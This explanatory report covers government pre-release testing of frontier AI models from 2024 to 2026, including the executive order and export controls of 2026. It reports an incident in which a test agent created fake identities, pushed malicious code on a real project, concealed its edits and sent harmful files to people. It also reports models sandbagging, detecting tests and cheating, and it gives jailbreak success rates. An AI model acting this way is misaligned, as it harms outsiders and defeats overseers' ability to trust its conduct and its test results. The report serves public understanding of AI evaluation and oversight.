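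In red-teaming without any jailbreak, 98% of Sonnet's answers to US AISI's harmful requests got the lowest helpfulness score. Under each of four jailbreaks, at least half the answers scored four or five out of five. With a jailbreak that UK AISI had developed against the earlier Sonnet, the upgraded model complied with about 78% of one set of harmful requests on a single try, and about 98% when the testers tried five times. A simple template also raised its compliance with harmful agent tasks, such as fraud and cybercrime, from 13% to 84%. One other known attack worked less well on the new model than on the old, so the safeguards had improved in places. UK AISI still concluded that they would not reliably stop a determined person.

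### How to read small differences

Sonnet solved only one fewer of the 40 public hacking tasks than the other model, 13 (32.5%) compared with 14 (35%).

The institutes gave each average a standard error, which estimates how far the score would typically move if they had drawn a different set of similar tasks. For a test in which each task is either solved or not, it is approximately

SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ N)

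where p is the share solved and N is the number of tasks. For Sonnet this gives √(0.325 × 0.675 ÷ 40), or about 7.4 percentage points, three times the gap of 2.5 points. If the two models had faced separate sets of tasks, the institutes would have needed nearly 2,900 tasks for each to make a gap that small twice as large as its own standard error. Giving both models the same tasks, as they did, reduces the number, but it would still be far above 40.

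The models' ranking also depended on the measure. US AISI calculated the average success rate of a single attempt as well, and Sonnet was slightly ahead of every comparison model on that measure, at 26.5% against 25.8% for the next best.

Sonnet's lead on the 14 British apprentice tasks is just as uncertain, since it amounts to five tasks (36%) against four (29%). Its lead on machine learning was wider, but that test had only nine tasks, and US AISI found no statistically significant improvement over the earlier Sonnet.

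Some differences between the models were probably too large to be due to chance. On the British non-expert tasks, Sonnet solved 90% and GPT-4o 52%, or about 26 tasks against 15, a gap more than three times its standard error. However, the institutes had tuned their agent software to the two Sonnet models, which may have widened the gap. The jailbreak results were even larger and did not depend on ranking the models.

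No model in either joint test solved any of the 16 Cybench tasks that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. For a government trying to judge the danger, this was more useful than knowing which company was ahead, because it suggested that the models could not yet do the hardest competition work on their own, at least with the software and number of attempts that US AISI gave them.

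### What the institutes found in o1

The institutes tested o1 on biology, hacking and software, but did not test its safeguards. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped US AISI with the hacking tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

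The institutes also tested the upgraded Sonnet again, so readers can compare the model's scores a month apart. The table uses the technical reports on both tests, the second of which is US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

| Test | o1 | Best comparison model | Sonnet in November report | Sonnet in December report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking tasks | 45% | 35% | 32.5% | 35% |
| British hacking tasks, non-expert level | 79% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
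| British hacking tasks, apprentice level | 36% or 46% | 46% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning programs | 48% | 49% | 57% | 49% |
| British software engineering tasks | 50% | 67% | 66% | 67% |

Sonnet's machine-learning score fell by eight points between the reports, although the model had not changed. The drop was nearly as large as Sonnet's lead over the best comparison model in November. US AISI had changed the test, allowing 100 messages per attempt instead of 60, running ten attempts instead of five, and listing results for eight tasks instead of nine. The standard errors do not cover such changes. A government that wants to know whether models are becoming more dangerous therefore has to rerun the old models each time it changes a test, as the institutes did here.

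The apprentice score for o1 is uncertain for a simpler reason. The report's summary gives 46%, but its results section and NIST's announcement give 36%. The results section also lists 13 tasks, and 36% of 13 is not a whole number. Perhaps one figure belongs to a different group of tasks. The institutes had little time to check their work, and a slip like this does little harm in a research report, but it would be serious if the law tied a company's permission to release a model to the score.

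The public hacking tasks provided the best evidence that o1 could do something new. It solved 18 of them, and the upgraded Sonnet solved 14. o1's 18 included every task that any comparison model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had. It therefore solved four tasks that Sonnet didn't, while Sonnet solved none that o1 didn't. If the two were equally able, o1 would come out ahead on all four by luck about one time in 16, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. The individual attempts strengthen the case. o1 solved one of the three new cryptography tasks in all ten tries, while every other model failed it every time. It succeeded three times on another and once on the last. o1 clearly had some ability the others lacked, though three tasks are too few to show how far that ability extended.

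A large difference between scores can also mislead. In one British test, the model had to notice when a tool was giving wrong answers. o1 succeeded 24% of the time and Sonnet 72%, over too many attempts for chance to explain the gap. This test accounts for about 7 of the 17 points by which o1 trailed Sonnet in software engineering. But OpenAI had given the institutes an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so they may have measured a fault that customers would never encounter. The institutes adapted their software to help o1 recover from errors, and warned that a version better suited to tools might do better on many tests.

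METR, the nonprofit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center's testing work, had similar trouble with an earlier version of o1. According to the safety document OpenAI (2024) published with o1, METR estimated that around 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including failures to use tools correctly. METR also lacked information about how OpenAI had trained o1 to use tools. The reports on training runs that Mulani and Whittlestone proposed might have made early testing more accurate if they had been extended to such details.

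### What governments learned that companies had not told them

OpenAI's results and the government's differed most clearly on hacking. OpenAI judged that o1 performed "comparably or worse than o1-preview" on the company's own tasks, solving 13% of the professional-level ones compared with 16% for o1-preview. In US AISI's tests, o1 did better, solving 18 tasks to o1-preview's 14. The tests used different tasks and software. OpenAI also tested a near-final, safety-trained version, while the institutes' version lacked some of the final safeguards. Nobody has published an explanation of the difference. Still, an official who had read only OpenAI's account would have seen no sign of progress in hacking, while the government's test gave a reason to look more closely at cryptography.

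The institutes also added to the public information about Sonnet's safeguards. In its *Model Card Addendum*, Anthropic reported that the upgraded model correctly refused 89.2% of toxic prompts from real conversations, down from 96.4% for its predecessor. Anthropic's staff had also tried to make the model misbehave in 14 policy areas and six languages, but the company described those results without scores. It also gave no scores for dangerous abilities, writing that the model was stronger in every area tested but did not need the stricter protections in the company's safety policy. The institutes published scores, task counts and margins of error, so outsiders could dispute their interpretation.

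OpenAI's published biology tests examined dangerous uses more directly than the government's did. OpenAI found that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and rated the risk as medium. US AISI published results only on ordinary research questions and wrote that it remained uncertain how o1's biological abilities would translate into real-world risk. One of its experiments illustrates the difficulty. When US AISI turned some multiple-choice questions into open ones, o1 and the other models generally did worse, but many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379, so the lower score partly reflected strict marking.

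UK AISI also tested both models' biological capabilities but withheld the findings, so British officials may have learned much more than the public record shows.

Government testers could also compare rival companies' models under similar conditions. US AISI compared Sonnet with o1-preview, although Anthropic had left the o1 family out of its own comparison tables because those models use so much computation before answering. Much of this testing did not require government access, since Cybench, LAB-Bench and the machine-learning tasks were public and a university could have run them once the models were on sale. Government involvement added the private British tasks, government security experts and a lead of a few weeks or days over everyone else.

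How much the government could learn from testing the models early depended on the time and access it had. Both reports call the testing period limited, but neither gives its length. UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities, so its scores were a lower bound. US AISI stopped each hacking attempt at 100 messages, although o1 was still solving new tasks late in its attempts, after the other models had mostly levelled off. Both institutes also spent far less on each task than a human doing the same work would cost, and a serious attacker could spend more.

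Before the joint tests, the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argued that UK AISI seemed to have had only shallow access to the earlier version in June 2024, and that users with more time might find dangerous abilities it had missed. In the October test, US AISI had a non-public version of the upgraded Sonnet that was built to help with any request. It used this version to grade answers to harmful requests, because an ordinary model might refuse to read them, but it does not appear to have tested that version for dangerous abilities.

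### Whether the tests changed anything

The institutes gave each company their initial findings before release, but there is no public evidence that either company acted on them, whether by delaying its model or altering a safeguard. Anthropic mentioned the joint test in its addendum but reported no results or changes that followed from it. OpenAI noted that the institutes had tested a version of o1, but its safety document left out their findings. Either company could have fixed a problem without saying so.

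Most of the published findings gave little reason for delay, since they put both models close to others already on sale. The weak safeguards were more serious, but the jailbreak that UK AISI reused worked even better on the earlier Sonnet, which anyone could already use, so holding back the upgrade would have protected the public only from the new model's added capabilities. The institutes cautioned against taking the results as a sign that either model was safe or appropriate for release.

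Later cooperation did lead to changes. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that its work with the institutes had grown from initial consultations into access at several stages of a model's development. By then US AISI had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the testers worked with early safeguards while Anthropic could still alter them, and their findings informed changes to its defences. Anthropic's account covers the year up to September 2025, which includes the Sonnet test, so that test may have contributed.

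## What the British institute learned from testing in 2025 and 2026

The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 each described a model at one moment, and no single test can show how fast models are improving. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier models over two years, so it could estimate that rate.

The institute still had far more resources than its American counterpart, CAISI. In May 2026 it had about 100 employees and £360 million of government money, while CAISI expected about $10 million for the year, The Star reported. Staff other than senior leaders could earn up to £145,000, and many had given up multimillion-dollar pay at AI companies. Ian Hogarth, the chair, had sold an early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and by May 2026 was heading for a valuation of $900 billion.

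The institute had replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" on 14 February 2025, which suggested a focus on crime and national security. But that year the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to Parliament that the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and the institute kept testing for loss of human control.

### How the institute measures change

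Until December 2025 the institute shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The full *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, without naming them. For each kind of task, researchers tracked the best score any model had reached so far, usually from ten attempts at each task.

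| Ability | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% solved, late 2023 | 50% solved, 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% solved, late 2023 | Over 40% solved, mid-2025 |
| Length of hacking task a model completes half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5% solved, early 2023 | Over 60% solved, summer 2025 |

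A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Researchers work this out from how often the model succeeds at tasks of different lengths, using a method METR developed. The institute estimated that the time horizon for hacking was doubling at least every eight months or so.

The self-replication score comes from 11 tasks, such as buying computing power or passing a financial company's identity checks. The best models were good at getting money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy of themselves on a new machine and keep it running. So a model that solves 60% of the tasks may still have no chance of completing all the steps needed to replicate itself.

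In biology, the institute had begun to study people as well as models, which partly filled a gap in the 2024 tests. It asked non-experts to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those with only the internet. The margin of error was wide, from 2.8 to 7.9, but even the low end is a large effect. Writing a feasible procedure is still some way from carrying it out successfully in a laboratory.

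Safeguards improved unevenly. The institute found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one leading model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model that came out six months later. Basic jailbreaks still worked on other recent models. In the institute's comparison, general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attack. Companies therefore can't expect safeguards to improve just because the models do, and officials can't infer how well a model is protected from how capable it is.

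These numbers probably understate what the models could do. In one experiment, staff spent two weeks improving the software a model used to operate its tools, and the model's score on hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Testers who have only a short time before a release can't do this for every model. The institute also often couldn't fine-tune the models, though some customers and anyone with the weights could.

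### The doubling time falls

The institute planned regular editions of the *Trends Report*. Its blog listed no second edition by late October 2026, but the institute had revised the report's most important estimate that May. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the time horizon for hacking had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared.

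If L is the time horizon today and d is the doubling time in months, the time horizon after t months is

L × 2^(t ÷ d)

The time horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the old doubling time of eight months, and about 5.9-fold at the new one of 4.7 months. The institute estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete, with 80% reliability, hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Getting from there to eight hours takes nearly five doublings, so anyone planning defences would have 39 months at the old rate and 23 at the new one.

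Two models did better than even the faster rate predicted. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview about six months after it released Sonnet 4.5. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. The institute could not tell whether these two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

The institute had only six such tasks, so it also had little left with which to measure further progress. Tests that all models pass or all models fail are of little use for that. The institute had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, with especially few timings for the longest tasks. However, leaving out any one model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's separate work on software tasks found a doubling time of 4.2 months.

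The institute allowed each model only 2.5 million tokens per task. This kept results comparable with those of older models, but newer models do much better with more tokens. The choice is awkward for a government because a fixed limit shows the trend most clearly, while a generous one better shows what a well-funded attacker could do. In a study listed on its blog in July 2026, the institute found that raising the limit changed how fast frontier models seemed to be improving.

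Repeated tests also showed how much warning officials can get by testing closed models early. In July the institute compared leading models whose weights anyone can download with the closed models of the big American companies. On hacking, the open models performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. If this holds, officials who find a dangerous ability in a closed model have perhaps half a year before anyone can run something similar without safeguards. They can use that time without any power over open models, as long as they have early access to the closed ones.

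### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because the company feared people would use the model to find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Officials could not have bought access to the model, so the testing depended on Anthropic's cooperation.

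AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The first used hacking tasks like those used to test Sonnet and o1 in 2024. No model could do the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

Such tasks test one skill at a time, while a real attack on a company requires many steps in the right order. The institute had therefore built a test called "The Last Ones", set in a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The model started with access to the network and had up to 100 million tokens for each attempt.

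Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its seven incomplete attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6's average. Testers who ran the simulation only once would have had roughly a 70% chance of not seeing Mythos Preview complete the attack.

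The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the part that involved ordinary office computers, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Anthropic then gave the institute a newer version of the same model, which completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, and it came without a product launch that might have prompted a new test.

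Neither simulation had anyone defending the network, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, and started work on simulations with active defences.

By 16 April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, had written an open letter to British business leaders. According to The Record, the letter cited the institute's finding that Mythos was more capable at hacking than earlier models. Kendall and Jarvis urged firms to follow the National Cyber Security Centre's guidance and sign up for its free Early Warning service, and said that regulators would advise the industries they oversee. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business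 leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reported that the Centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, had published his own letter in the Financial Times. The governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, warned of risks to the whole financial system.

The ministers wrote in their letter that AI models' hacking ability was doubling every four months, according to Tom Quinn, a journalist at the technology news site DIGIT. The institute's February estimate was 4.7 months. The ministers may have rounded down or allowed for the newest models. They had used the institute's research on the trend a month before the public could read how the institute had arrived at its estimate.

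There is much less evidence of what firms did in response. The open letter could not require them to act, but it advised basic security, which also protects against ordinary attackers. Firms would therefore have lost little by following the advice if Mythos turned out to be less dangerous than it looked.

Some experts thought the danger was exaggerated. The security researcher Bruce Schneier said people had issued similar warnings about earlier AI tools. Sceptics also pointed out, as Epoch AI reports, that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The institute's test was still useful, because Anthropic could gain from making its model sound formidable, while the institute had no model to sell and could confirm the main claim and state the limits of the evidence. Its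 test of GPT-5.5 a few weeks later also established that the ability was not limited to one company's models.

This was the kind of result Whittlestone and Clark had hoped for in 2021. The government learned of a new ability while few people could use it, and could judge the size of the change by comparing the results with those of older models. However, nobody in government had to decide whether to limit Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had already held it back. The test therefore shows how early access can help a state prepare, but not what would happen if officials and a company disagreed about a release.

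### The attack on a real software project

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in one of the institute's tests acted against people and organisations outside it. The institute was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one, and ran seven models on them 122 times in all. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It also had the companies' anti-hacking filters switched off to find out the most the models could do.

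In the most serious case, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code.

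The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. It later counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs and found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. By these figures, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts in public that later agents found and used. Most of the actions were part of one connected effort.

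The institute accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task the intended way. Nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. The institute had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk for weaker models, and did not reconsider soon enough. But the agent behaved this way even in some runs where it had everything it needed, so the mistake in the instructions can't be the whole explanation.

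It is also uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to the institute's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. At one point the model wrote in its reasoning that GitHub, the website that hosts the project, was probably "genuinely real". Yet it seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

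It matters whether the model mistook real people for characters in an exercise, because knowingly deceiving them would be a more serious fault. The results of the institute's first analysis were mixed. In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a further study of why Mythos 5 pursued the attack.

A test of ability alone, such as the Mythos Preview evaluation, would have missed this behaviour because it measured only whether a model could attack a network when told to. The July runs showed what a model might do unasked. The institute could then look for the same behaviour elsewhere, and in September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The finding also matters for companies' own laboratories, where staff may use powerful models with fewer filters than customers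 get.

But the institute learned this by exposing strangers to an attack from a government laboratory. In several cases the agent failed only because a person was careful. Open internet access and missing filters made the test both informative and dangerous. Critics of the 2024 tests had reason to want deeper access, and the July incident shows that testers who have it need better containment.

Testers outside government have had this problem too. Anthropic found four similar incidents in hacking tests built by another of its partners. Those testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the open internet by mistake.

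UK AISI has since required staff to justify internet access for each test and started building monitoring that can block an agent during a run. It also planned an outside review by METR. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Stricter controls could make future tests safer, but they may also make simulations less realistic and therefore somewhat less informative.

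### Models that recognise a test

Testing relies on a model behaving in the test as it would elsewhere. For the *Trends Report*, the institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. It found no case in which a model wrote that it meant to underperform. In a few cases, though, a model detected that it was being tested and acted differently.

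The search could catch only what a model wrote down. When researchers instructed models to sandbag, their detection methods worked less well on a larger model with a more complex task, partly because deliberate failure on such a task looks much like a genuine mistake. As models get better at hard tasks, this matters more to a government that relies on a low score as reassurance.

Hiding a test is difficult too. In April 2026 the institute put an agent on an isolated machine within its research platform and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. In July the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Cheating may raise a model's score above its real ability and sandbagging lowers it, so officials can't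 correct for both by adding a safety margin in one direction.

Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret for the same reason. If a new model attacks outsiders less often than an older one, its developer may have made it better behaved, or the model may be reacting to signs that it is being tested. The institute can see the model's answers and much of its written reasoning. Knowing how the company trained the model would help the institute decide which explanation is right, but companies generally do not share that information.

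### Access without authority

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that in November 2026 the institute still had no legal power to make a company share a model. That autumn, after a request from the White House, it lost early access to new American models for 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with uncovering dozens of vulnerabilities, but want it to depend less on early access, for instance by helping to set standards for private testing firms in Britain.

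Companies do fix problems that the institute reports. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, told The New York Times that companies try to repair a weakness and then report back. His team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Companies have good reason to fix such a weakness, because a repair is much less of a burden than a delayed release. The institute has no comparable influence over a company when the solution is to delay the release.

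Outsiders still see only part of the institute's work. The *Trends Report* does not name the company whose safeguards were broken in 10 minutes, so customers can't avoid that company and rivals can't shame it. The institute did name the models in its Mythos and GPT-5.5 evaluations, which suggests it can sometimes publish more.

In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had waited almost two months for confirmation of a meeting with the institute that it had requested in July. The same month Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the same letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she said Matt Clifford, who had represented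 Sunak at the Bletchley summit, had a clear conflict of interest because he was taking a lobbying role with Anthropic while chairing a public research agency.

In October the government announced new measures against AI threats, including legislative changes and a new incident response system, according to Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people could control it. He cited the institute's finding that AI systems' contribution to improving AI had sped up sharply in recent months, as AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can* (2026) relays from Reuters. The institute warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems,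 according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham called for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. If negotiations took a year, the hacking tasks that models can complete would become nearly six times longer in that time, at the growth rate the institute had measured before Mythos Preview.

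## The American order of June 2026: voluntary access and secret tests

After President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the federal government relied mainly on voluntary agreements to see companies' models before release. CAISI, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, tested models under these agreements. On 2 June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, a more systematic attempt, which asks developers to let the government examine models with strong hacking abilities before sharing them with outside partners. Companies may decline. But ten days later the Commerce Department used a different law to restrict two of Anthropic's models, which gave other companies reason to wonder how free they were to refuse.

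### What the order asks for

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop classified tests of how well models can hack and to set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), reads the order as giving the NSA the final say over which models meet the threshold. The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.

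Those 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that these might be companies that run critical infrastructure. Such partners can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get a similar one, so officials can act on what they learn without any power over the developer. The order sets no minimum period of access, so a company could offer the government two days and still be taking part, unless the agencies' framework requires more.

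An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited AI executives to a signing in late May but abruptly postponed it. Some industry officials wanted to cut the period to 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The final period is 30 days, much closer to the 14 days they wanted than to the draft's 90.

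The number of days mattered to both testers and companies. UK AISI's staff had needed two weeks just to improve the software for one model, so testers who did the same in a 14-day window would have no time left for other work. A company that waited 90 days might find that a rival had already released a better model. At the growth rate UK AISI measured before Mythos Preview, the hacking tasks that the best models can complete become about 16% longer in 30 days and 55% longer in 90.

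### How it differs from the duty of 2023

| Point | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| What makes a general model covered | More than 10^26 operations in training | Results on classified hacking tests |
| Who can tell whether a model is covered | The developer | The NSA |
| Dangers of interest | Biological weapons, hacking, influence on events, self-copying | Hacking |
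| What the government receives | Written reports, including company test results | Access to the model |
| When it receives this | From the planning of a training run | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Testing ability directly avoids the main weakness of the compute threshold, which was too high to cover capable models such as OpenAI's o3. The new order would cover models based on how well they hack, regardless of their size. An ability test also doesn't go out of date when developers learn to train with less compute. But officials can't test a model before it exists, so they lose the early notice of planned training runs that Biden wanted. They recover some of that time if developers choose to approach the government about a model still under development.

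Because the tests are classified, a developer can't tell on its own whether a model is covered. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, the law firm Latham & Watkins advises companies whose models have significant hacking abilities to expect to have to ask whether they are covered. Because the system is voluntary, a company may never ask, and the NSA may then have nothing to test until the model is on sale. The Congressional Research Service also warns that the system will miss models if major developers stay out, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to reveal the danger.

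Trump's order is also much narrower in subject. It would not cover a model that was poor at hacking, even if the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon or tended to evade human control. CAISI could still test for these dangers under its own agreements, but the order doesn't ask developers to provide access for that purpose.

The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), sees continuity between the order and the voluntary safety commitments that the Biden White House obtained from AI companies in 2023. Those commitments are a better comparison than the reporting duty. American officials had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their release in 2024, so Arnold & Porter overstates the change when it says the order involves the federal government in development before release for the first time. The order does add a standing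 process with a formal threshold, led by security agencies.

### CAISI and the limits on its reports

The order doesn't name CAISI. It requires the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. The White House added the Secretary to the consultation after the May draft, according to BGR. The government's assessments may still build on CAISI's existing evaluations, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

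CAISI had published some of its work, including a September 2025 report on security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and a May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal ran a story headlined "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow". Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, cited the story in a letter to two White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He referred to reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

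Budd supported giving the NSA a role but wanted CAISI to keep working alongside it and, as far as possible, to keep publishing its findings. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's public reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His letter relies on the newspaper's report, so it doesn't independently confirm that CAISI received the instruction.

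If CAISI did stop publishing, outsiders lost a useful check. In 2024 readers could see that the government's hacking tests showed progress in o1 that OpenAI's own tests had missed, and they could spot mistakes in the government's work. Officials can learn just as much from a secret report, but outsiders can't tell whether those officials have interpreted it well.

### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

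At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The rule applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

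Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. It had ninety minutes to comply, according to a lawsuit by the American nonprofit Protect Democracy, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026).

Lutnick's legal authority came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). He used an "is-informed letter", a private notice that one company needs a licence for exports it could otherwise make without one. The department had regularly sent such letters to companies selling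 chips to China, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

The legal argument had weak points. BIS had stated in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let the bureau control remote access. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use a regulation about particular countries to restrict every foreign person. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers.

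Lutnick cited a risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, according to the letter, which Reuters saw (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). He didn't give Anthropic details. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, and wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. By Anthropic's account, the demonstration it saw uncovered only minor, already known weaknesses, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. Mayer Brown, citing press reports, gives a more alarming version in which researchers had unlocked the model's ability to find unknown weaknesses and write working attacks. Nobody has published enough evidence to show which description is right.

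The warning came from Amazon, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and the administration thought Anthropic had failed to take it seriously. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler denied to a House committee that officials had acted on a phone call, and said they had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models, S&P Global (2026) reports. He also confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require such a review.

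Lutnick relaxed the restriction in stages. On 26 June he let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He kept the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic planned to restore Fable 5 worldwide the next day. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and deal with them. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick said he had relied on an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models.

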